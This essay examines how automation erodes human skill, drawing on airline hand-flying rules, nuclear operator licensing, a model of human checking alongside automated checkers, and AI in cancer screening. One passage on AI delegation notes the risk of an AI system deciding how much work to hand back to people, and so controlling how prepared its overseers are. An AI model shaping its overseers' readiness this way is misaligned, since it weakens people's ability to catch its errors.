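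Simulator practice helps only if it includes some surprises. The FAA acknowledges that pilots know many of the standard exercises well, and that doing well in them may not show how skilled a pilot is in other situations. It suggests unexpected tasks, such as flying by hand from 20 miles out to a runway in sight, with no flight director or automatic thrust. An experiment by Casner and colleagues supports this concern, since pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults in their regular training handled the faults in the experiment no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse little beyond a few familiar failures.

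European regulators are more cautious than the FAA about pilots practicing manual flying with passengers on board. EASA found that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. In the June 2025 revision of its advice, EASA noted that the FAA's guidance allows extensive hand-flying on normal flights, and called for a careful assessment of the conditions first. EASA's advice is voluntary, like the FAA's, and the agency decided that the concern did not justify a binding safety directive.

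Ebbatson studied pilots who had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month. His results suggest that more practice is better but do not show how much is enough, which makes it hard to set a required minimum. Waiting for that evidence would mean relying on encouragement, which does least for the pilots who avoid hand-flying. Even a rough minimum would reach them. However, a captain who is short of the minimum at the end of the month might fly by hand in poor conditions to meet it. Regulators could reduce that risk by counting over a longer period and letting pilots make up a shortfall in the simulator.

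A minimum of this kind would be easier to enforce than most rules about skill. Airliners record what their control systems are doing, and EASA already wants airlines to use flight data to see how hand-flying affects precision. Airlines could match the same recordings with the roster to see how much practice each pilot had, although hours of practice don't measure skill.

### The price of more hand-flying

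Practising manual flying on a passenger flight carries some risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They set the flight director incorrectly, drifted a little too high, then switched the flight director off and continued on the basic instruments. The pilot could not keep the approach stable and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway, causing substantial damage. British investigators cited the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant factor. The accident is an argument for more practice, with much of it done in a simulator.

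Pilots told Ebbatson that they felt caught between turning the automation off, which raised their workload and might take them outside the airline's limits, and leaving it on, which would let their skills fade. When he asked the 66 pilots in his main experiment whether flying a highly automated aircraft had affected their manual ability, 77% said it had got worse.

Despite the loss of skill, fatal accidents per flight have fallen a great deal since the early jet airliners, over the same decades in which cockpits became automated. Engines, navigation aids, collision warnings and training also improved, so automation does not explain the whole decline. EASA nevertheless believes that automation contributed substantially, because it carries out routine procedures precisely and on time and leaves less room for error. It also reduces the crew's workload, which frees attention for monitoring.

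Pilots spend only part of that freed attention on monitoring. Casner and colleagues interrupted their pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Their minds wandered less when they flew by hand, as Bainbridge's argument about active operators would predict.

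The case for banning automation of tasks that pilots can do themselves is weak. Researchers have measured modest losses in hand-flying skill, which matter mainly in the rare minutes after automation fails, while the benefits of automation apply on every flight. A ban would give up some of those benefits for practice that pilots could get in other ways. It would also help least with diagnosing unfamiliar faults, which looks like the most dangerous weakness, because a pilot could fly by hand for a year without encountering one.

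Less drastic changes than restricting automation could address the specific gaps in pilots' skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest manual skills training for long-haul crews, or rosters that mix short and long flights so that pilots land more often. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding, which pilots can do on a desktop simulator. They also consider having pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

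### Flying with fewer pilots

The second pilot helps oversee both the machine and the other pilot. On Flight 447, the co-pilot who was not flying noticed the climb and said so. The BEA judged that his instructions were imprecise but would have been good enough for the short term if the pilot flying had followed them. Airline pilots also gain experience in the right-hand seat beside a captain, much as railway firemen once learned to drive beside an engineer.

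European regulators have nonetheless explored doing without the second pilot. In November 2022, the same week the FAA published its guidance on hand-flying, EASA asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, to develop standards for flying large airliners with smaller crews or a single pilot. Niles, in *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*, quotes EASA's condition that such flights be at least as safe as current ones. American railroads must meet a similar test before they run a train with one person.

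Showing that one pilot is as safe as two would require evidence about the moments that pilots found hardest in the skill studies. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, each pilot flew with a second pilot who carried out routine tasks but had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. The experiment therefore roughly simulated a pilot diagnosing faults alone, and 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning. A better-designed cockpit might have diagnosed the fault for them, but they would have had little independent ability to check the diagnosis.

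According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the European regulator EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025 and was still considering public comments in September 2026. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. One system shown in September 2026 helps crews compare options in emergencies and other difficult decisions, and its maker says the pilot still decides. In June 2026, EASA had extended its technical guidance to what it calls advanced automation, where the human user may be somewhere else or "not present during the operation". Practice at hand-flying protects passengers only if someone on board or at a remote control station can take over.

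## Reactor operators and how much reserve skill is enough

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each American reactor operator, and its licence rules require a minimum number of shifts and regular tests. Aviation regulators have declined to set a similar practice quota for hand-flying. The NRC's licence rules don't limit what a plant may automate. The NRC did not tie the number of shifts to any measured level of skill, so the quota doesn't show how much skill a plant needs to hold in reserve. In a 2026 paper on human checking, Gan and Gan try to answer that question with a mathematical model.

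### Shifts, tests and simulated accidents

A reactor operator's licence covers a single plant. The eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* requires an operator to spend at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts on the job each quarter to keep the licence active. This is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of full-time work. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague before returning to the controls, including a complete tour of the plant and shift handovers. At research reactors and others that generate no power, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

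The quota probably matters most to licence holders who have moved to desk jobs, since anyone on a regular rota would exceed it. An operator could meet it by spending all seven shifts watching automatic systems hold the plant steady, so it preserves familiarity with the plant more than skill at controlling it. That familiarity is still valuable when an operator has to take over suddenly, as Bainbridge noted, and the tour and handovers help to restore it.

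Tests and exercises do more for control skills. Section 55.59, also in the eCFR, requires every operator to complete a continuously repeating refresher programme, with each cycle lasting up to 24 months. Operators take a written examination and an annual operating test. The operating test samples abilities that the eCFR lists separately, including controlling the plant in normal, abnormal and emergency situations and removing the heat that the fuel gives off after a shutdown.

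The standard refresher programme has 27 exercises, though not all apply to every design. Each year operators start up and shut down the reactor, run the steam generators by hand, and change the power by at least 10% with the control rods on manual. They also practise responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. Every two years they practise rarer faults, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. They can rehearse the accidents on a simulator that behaves like their own plant. A plant may replace the standard programme with one based on its own analysis of the job, if the NRC approves.

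A strict rule limiting machines to what people cannot do would forbid a plant to automate running steam generators or changing power, because operators can do both by hand. It would still allow a system that shuts the reactor down faster than anyone could react. The NRC's approach lets machines do the routine work while operators show every year that they could do it themselves. It also covers accidents that manual work would not, because an operator could run a plant by hand for a whole career without meeting a serious coolant leak.

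Enforcement is fairly simple, because the licence holders work at known sites and the plant must keep their examination papers and test results. The NRC can ask to see a plant's tests or give the tests itself. It can also suspend or revoke a licence and seek civil penalties in court. Wilfully violating the shift or testing rules can be a crime.

### A looser requirement for new reactors

In March 2026 the NRC finalised a separate set of rules, Part 53, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Companies can license a plant under Part 53 or through the older routes, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

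Under Part 53, each plant designs a programme in which operators do the job often enough to stay proficient and know the state of the plant (eCFR, *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*). The rule sets no fixed number of shifts, but the NRC must approve the programme. Operators take a full examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails stops work until they have retrained and passed.

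Plants that do not rely on operators to control an accident get more freedom. A design qualifies under the eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* only if it meets its safety criteria without human action and no plausible human error can disable its safety features. Its operators still need training, examinations and a proficiency programme under the eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, but the plant proposes how often to examine them. The definitions in the eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* allow for automation, including plants that adjust their output to demand automatically.

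The looser rule makes sense for a reactor whose operators have little to do in an emergency. But it is harder to enforce than a count of shifts, and someone has to decide how much practice "as needed" means. The older licence rules may change too. In its February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the NRC said it expected to propose revisions that April. The seven-shift quota was still in force in July.

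### Measuring what people and checkers contribute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, consider an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. They ask how many errors the staff would catch when the checker breaks down or the work changes in ways it can't handle.

A count of caught errors is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan therefore use the sensitivity index d', a standard measure from the study of how people detect faint signals:

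d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases flagged. The function z turns each rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound cases at the same rate has a d' of 0, however many errors they catch.

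The model combines a person with a checker by assuming that each takes a noisy reading of the same case. The true value is zero if the case is sound and some fixed amount if it contains the error. A person's d' is that fixed amount divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The best way to combine two independent readings is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. The precision of the average (one divided by its variance) is then the sum of the two precisions. Because d' squared is proportional to precision, it also adds. Two independent reviewers who each have a d' of 1 therefore have a joint d' of about 1.41, the square root of 2.

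The total has three parts:

d'² = what untrained people would notice + trained skill + the checker

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, these parts are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. They add up to 8.96, which gives a d' of 2.993 and a detection rate of 91.1% when 5% of sound cases are wrongly flagged. Without the checker's 6.25, the total drops to 2.71 and the staff catch only half the errors.

### Why a better checker can weaken the reserve

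The organisation in the model decides each period how much to spend on practice and training. Skill fades by 15% a period, and maintaining it takes money and working time, which the organisation weighs against the harm from missed errors.

Extra skill is worth less when the checker already catches nearly everything. Suppose staff with the skill level in the example above gain one more unit of skill. By Gan and Gan's formula, their detection rate without a checker would rise from 50% to 61%. With the weakest of the model's three checkers it would rise from 72% to 79%, and with the strongest it would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. An organisation that buys a better checker therefore has less reason to pay for practice.

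The table gives the results for the three checkers, after each has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Checker | Checker's own d'² | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill (d'²) | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
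| Strongest | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Moving from the weakest checker to the strongest raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% at the moment the checker fails. These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from a real organisation. Detection is lowest at the moment of failure because staff start rebuilding their skill at once. Ten periods later, the gap in detection between the strongest and weakest checkers has shrunk to about 6 percentage points.

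The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm of every missed error, but it still gives up practice because the strong checker leaves it better off overall. An organisation that bore only part of the harm would keep even less skill. Over a long run in which the checker is down a fifth of the time, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During interruptions, the organisation with the strongest checker misses more, at 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

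So in this model, refusing the better checker to protect skill would let more errors through. But the totals hold only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, and a single change to a system can both break the checker and introduce new errors. If neither organisation changed its training, the one with the strongest checker would miss more errors overall than the other once roughly 40% of errors arrived during interruptions.

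The value of reserve skill also depends on how long interruptions last. If a checker is down a fifth of the time in short, random gaps, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units of avoided harm, whether or not the checker is working today. If the same downtime comes in long outages, that unit is worth 4.38 during an outage and only 1.98 while the checker works. Long outages thus give managers a strong reason to rebuild skill after a failure and a weaker one to maintain it beforehand. A customer can therefore learn little about how ready its own staff will be from a supplier's promise that its checker will be available 80% of the time.

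### When the result fails

The result depends on a better checker making human skill less valuable. In the model, this always happens if the organisation accepts false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound cases. Under a stricter limit, reviewers need strong evidence before they flag anything, so they catch few errors when their evidence is weak. Extra evidence from a checker may then bring them close to the point where a little more skill makes a large difference, so a better checker can make skill more valuable. This exception mostly concerns weak checkers. The result holds under any limit if the checker can catch at least half the errors with the help of untrained people.

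The result can also fail if people and checkers are not independent sources of evidence. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, as a scan does for a doctor who knows what to look for. In other cases, the person and the checker rely on the same faulty reference material and make the same mistakes, so their d' squared values can no longer be added. If staff contribute nothing until the checker fails, a better checker does not by itself reduce the value of their skill, because they use it only after the checker has failed.

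Another possibility is that skill at a particular task fades slowly, or that cheap training replaces the lost practice. The studies of pilots and colonoscopy have not settled this because they could not isolate lost practice as the cause. The model may also understate the value of skill because it does not account for how practised staff might repair a broken checker sooner.

### How large the reserve must be

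A promise to retrain staff after a checker fails does not protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this with different made-up numbers. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff who start at exactly 1 meet the requirement at the first decision but fall below it at the next three, with skill levels of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729.

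To be at 1 on the fourth decision, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. More generally, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting stock must be at least the requirement divided by q to the power L − 1. This minimum grows quickly with training time. If q is 0.9 and training takes eight periods, it is about 2.09 times the requirement.

Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If new recruits were due to add 0.1 units of skill every period, they would exactly replace the loss, and a starting stock of 1 would be enough. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if outside experts can arrive quickly.

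How much skill staff need depends on how many errors they must catch and how many false alarms the organisation will accept. Catching 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate takes 8.31 units of trained skill, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound cases during an interruption lowers the requirement to 4.26 units. Staff would then hold back more good work, but the delays may be tolerable for a short period.

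The extreme version of the same choice is to stop work altogether, which an office can often do until its checker is running again. Reactor operators can shut the plant down, but they still have to cool the fuel afterward, which is one reason they rehearse a loss of shutdown cooling.

### What a minimum would cost

A minimum level of detection applies however unlikely a failure is, whereas an organisation that minimises total expected losses will spend little on preparing for a very unlikely one. The minimum is therefore more expensive in some cases, but nobody has to estimate the odds of a rare event to enforce it.

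Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring an organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of errors whenever the checker fails. The requirement adds no cost with the weakest or middle checker, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units, which include training, lost working time and the expected harm from errors. That is still lower than the cost with the middle checker (1.203) or the weakest (1.835).

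In this example, the best checker with an enforced reserve is much cheaper than a weaker checker that keeps people in practice naturally. This is a good argument for a practice floor over a ban, though different assumptions about the cost of training or the harm from errors could narrow the gap. A 50% minimum is also modest, and a regulator who wanted staff to catch 90% of errors unaided would have to require far more skill.

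### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation can only enforce such a minimum if it can measure how well people detect errors unaided. Natural errors are often too rare for a test, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in cases that experts have already verified, much as software engineers insert faults to see whether their tests catch them. Reactor operators face a similar test when an instructor starts a simulated accident.

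Staff review a mixture of faulty and sound cases, both with the checker and without it. The difference between the two d' squared values measures how much the checker adds to their performance. The organisation also scores the checker alone on the same cases to measure how much it could add. If staff gain less than this, they may be deferring to the checker's mistakes, or staff and the checker may be picking up the same evidence. Repeating the checker-only test on recent work can reveal whether the checker has become less accurate.

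Small tests can detect only large gaps. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d' squared is about 0.8 for the organisation with the middle checker. That is precise enough to distinguish its unaided score of 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90% of errors. But a test of this size could not detect the 0.37 that the organisation would lose in one period without practice. To detect that decline, the organisation would have to combine results from many people, use more cases, or wait longer between tests.

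Planted errors also measure only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. If a checker fails because the work has changed, staff will face unfamiliar cases, and a test built from familiar ones will overstate how well they can handle them. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual.

Gan and Gan propose that organisations copy the structure of the reactor rules by setting a minimum amount of unaided checking, regularly testing staff without aids, and requiring supervised work from anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the number of errors staff must catch rather than hours. This would fix the main weakness of the seven-shift quota, which is that an operator can meet it just by watching.

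The same tests could show whether automation causes the loss of skill. In Gan and Gan's proposed study, teams would receive a checking tool in random order and take repeated tests without it. Researchers would separately assign extra training at random to see whether it makes up for the lost practice.

### Handing some tasks back to people

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose building human practice into the way AI systems share out work. In their framework, AI agents divide a job into parts and assign each part to another agent or a person. Like Bainbridge, the researchers worry that people who are given only the difficult cases will lack the routine experience to handle them well.

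As a remedy, they suggest that a delegation system should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks that it would otherwise have given to a machine, to maintain their skills. This is a loose form of practice floor, because they set no quota for these tasks. They report no experiment on whether the method works.

Tomašev and colleagues make a more detailed suggestion for junior staff, who often learn a job through the small, repetitive tasks that agents are likely to take first. The system would track each person's progress and assign work slightly beyond what they can do. An agent might begin by supplying a template or doing part of the task, then give less help as the person improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work. For experienced staff, they suggest requiring a written explanation with each judgment, or a list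 of ways the decision could go wrong, to keep people thinking about what they approve.

Handing tasks back to people could give them practice that closely resembles the real job, which simulators sometimes fail to provide. It is hard to decide how many tasks to hand back and which ones. Easy tasks would do little to prepare a reviewer who will have to find subtle errors. If reviewers' unaided scores on planted-error tests fell, a manager could hand back more work. Having the manager set the amount would be safer than leaving it to the AI system, which would then control how well prepared its overseers were.

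Competition would discourage companies from handing tasks back to people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents competing on price and speed may skip expensive safety checks, and they want mandatory checks for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions. A company under the same pressure could save money by handing back fewer tasks each year, and people might not notice until the system failed. A required minimum, like the NRC's quota of shifts, would make that harder.

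## Cancer screening with AI

Screening programmes look for early signs of cancer in people who feel well. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In mammography, radiologists look for tumours on X-rays of the breast. AI programs now help with both tests. One kind draws a box around a suspicious spot on the live colonoscopy video, and another scores each mammogram for risk and marks suspicious areas.

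Trained people can do both jobs, so a strict ability test would forbid both kinds of AI. A looser rule that lets machines add to human work would permit the colonoscopy tool, because the doctor still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel. The mammography system is a harder case, since it also replaces many of the second readings that radiologists used to do. Hospitals record what their doctors find, so researchers can estimate how much using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance and how many cancers a ban would cause doctors to miss.

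### The drop at four Polish centres

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this measure at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. From then on, the tool switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those that the same doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

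The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. Detection fell at all four centres. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size is uncertain.

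The growths that doctors missed may have been mostly minor. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it. But advanced adenomas and cancers are rarely found, so a study of this size could easily fail to detect a modest decline.

### What else changed in Poland

Besides introducing AI, the centres began taking more patients from their waiting lists midway through the study, using capacity freed when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that a heavier workload could have left doctors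 tired or short of time. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

The later group of patients also had more men, which should have raised detection, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the drop remained. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

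The results with the tool switched on make this more plausible. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, compared with 28.4% unaided a few months earlier. If the patients were similar, a useful tool should have raised the rate. Either fewer of the later patients had adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive with or without the tool, and it made up only part of the loss. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

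Some of the drop may have occurred because the initial rates were high by chance, since unusually high figures tend to fall when measured again. The drop was largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, where detection fell by about 12 points from 39.7%. Among the doctors, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small sample. His objection applies better to individual doctors than to the overall rate, which covers 1,443 patients.

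If the AI did cause the drop, lost skill may not be the reason. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when the tool was on.

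These doctors also kept practising. They inspected the whole bowel even when using AI, and they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it after their centres introduced it. A rule requiring doctors to do at least 40% of their procedures unaided would therefore have changed nothing at these centres. If AI makes people look less carefully, extra practice is a weak remedy, and so is a rule that forbids automation but allows augmentation.

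### Evidence from Japan and Norway

Doctors at a Japanese centre also alternated between working with and without AI, but for much longer. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed them for three years after the centre put a detection tool in half its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. For each group of doctors, they kept a running total to track whether detection was improving or worsening.

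In one study, doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline after an AI tool was introduced. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand got better at finding them without the tool, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. The study also covered a single centre and excluded procedures by novices.

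Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the study had found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without the tool and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the tool to make much difference. Differences between the patients are a likelier explanation, but if so, the study has a further weakness, because the matching had not made the two groups alike.

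*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Norway in which 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which does not require a laboratory report.

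The six experienced doctors scored 28.3% before the tool was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors scored 31.9% before, 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% after. Their apparent lasting gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

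For experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial is good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. The odds of a detection after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish ratio, 0.69, is outside that range. However, the two studies counted different things, and Polish doctors could have missed more adenomas under 5 millimetres without affecting a measure like Norway's.

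Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect is temporary. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This does not explain the Japanese result, because those doctors alternated for three years. Perhaps doctors lose the most skill in the first months and then adapt. A change in the Polish patients would be a simpler explanation, since it would mean that the doctors there lost little or no skill, but nobody has shown that the patients changed.

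A better test would give doctors the tool at randomly chosen times, keep the mix of patients steady and record both small adenomas and inspection times. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials of this kind. In a reply, Okumura lists their study with a 2025 paper by Takasu and colleagues and another on trainees, and concludes that such studies differ too much in length, population and method to settle the question.

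### Doctors who learned with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) addresses never-skilling by comparing three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did alone and without AI.

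The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They appear to have spent about a minute longer inspecting each bowel, although that figure was missing for 38% of the procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look more thoroughly from the frequent alerts during training.

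This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because it depends on six doctors and nothing indicates that they were assigned to a training method at random. One unusually careful doctor among the three who trained with AI could account for much of the difference. The study does show that people can learn to find adenomas with AI and then do well without it, at least when they learn under supervision.

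*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) quotes an editorial which warned that trainees might rely on AI, and that this could hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. A training programme could guard against this by testing every trainee without AI before they qualify.

### How much the colonoscopy tool helps

Whether any loss of skill is worth accepting depends on how much the tool adds. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues objected that trials like these may overstate the tool's benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the comparison group would perform worse than doctors who had never used it.

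A study at American veterans' hospitals avoids this problem because the doctors in its comparison group worked at hospitals that had not received the tool. Researchers chose 42 hospitals at random to receive the tool and compared them with 97 others, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Calafiore reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with the tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The benefit did not depend on how long ago the doctors had qualified. Half of the doctors who answered a survey complained of too many false alarms. The editorial on trainees accompanied this study.

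A German trial found no significant benefit. Ten doctors in private practices, who had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). The trial had only 914 patients, so it could easily have missed an improvement as large as the American one. Zhou's department at Stanford also tried an AI tool for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

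The American figures suggest that banning the tool would leave adenomas undiscovered in about 49 of every 1,000 patients, after allowing for the slight fall at the hospitals without it. Nobody knows how many cancers that would cause. Many of the extra growths the tool finds are tiny adenomas, most of which would probably never have become dangerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the tool reduces bowel cancer or deaths. Doctors using it also remove more harmless polyps. The American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against such tools because the evidence on long-term outcomes was so weak.

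Neither the harm to doctors' skill nor the benefit to patients from using AI in colonoscopy is certain. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that their result did not mean doctors should avoid AI, and advised them to track their detection rates with and without it. Clinics could do this simply by switching the tool off on random days, as the Polish centres did, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

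### The Swedish mammography trial

The benefit of AI is clearer in mammography. Two radiologists normally read each scan in the Swedish programme. European guidelines recommend this, but many countries have too few radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The work is repetitive because readers look at hundreds of images a week, and most show no sign of cancer.

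*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every scan. The AI determined whether a second would read it too, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

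The researchers then waited to see which women developed interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Each total is the sum of the two rows above it.

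| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total known cancers, per 1,000 women | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI helped radiologists find more cancers without increasing false alarms. It also reduced the number of readings by 44.3% in the interim results and 44.2% in the full trial. Almost all of the reduction came from second readings. The AI sent about 90% of scans to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With 90 scans read once and 10 read twice, 100 scans need 110 readings, compared with 200 under ordinary double reading.

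Results elsewhere are similar. Denmark's programme detected 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings before it introduced AI and 8.2 afterwards, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. These were not randomised trials, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 13.8% higher with AI in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each scan. The review also describes a trial in which one radiologist, with AI in place of a second, found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

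### What a ban would cost per 1,000 cancers

Screening with AI catches 805 of every 1,000 known cancers, compared with 738 for two radiologists working without it. A strict rule limiting AI to tasks beyond human ability would exclude it from screening, so about 67 more cancers per 1,000 would be missed. The confidence intervals for the two sensitivity figures imply that this difference could range from about 6 to nearly 130.

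This estimate treats the cancers in the two groups as comparable, which is not quite right. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the comparison group. Most of the extra cancers AI found had not shown up in the comparison group by the end of the follow-up. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, who would then have been treated unnecessarily.

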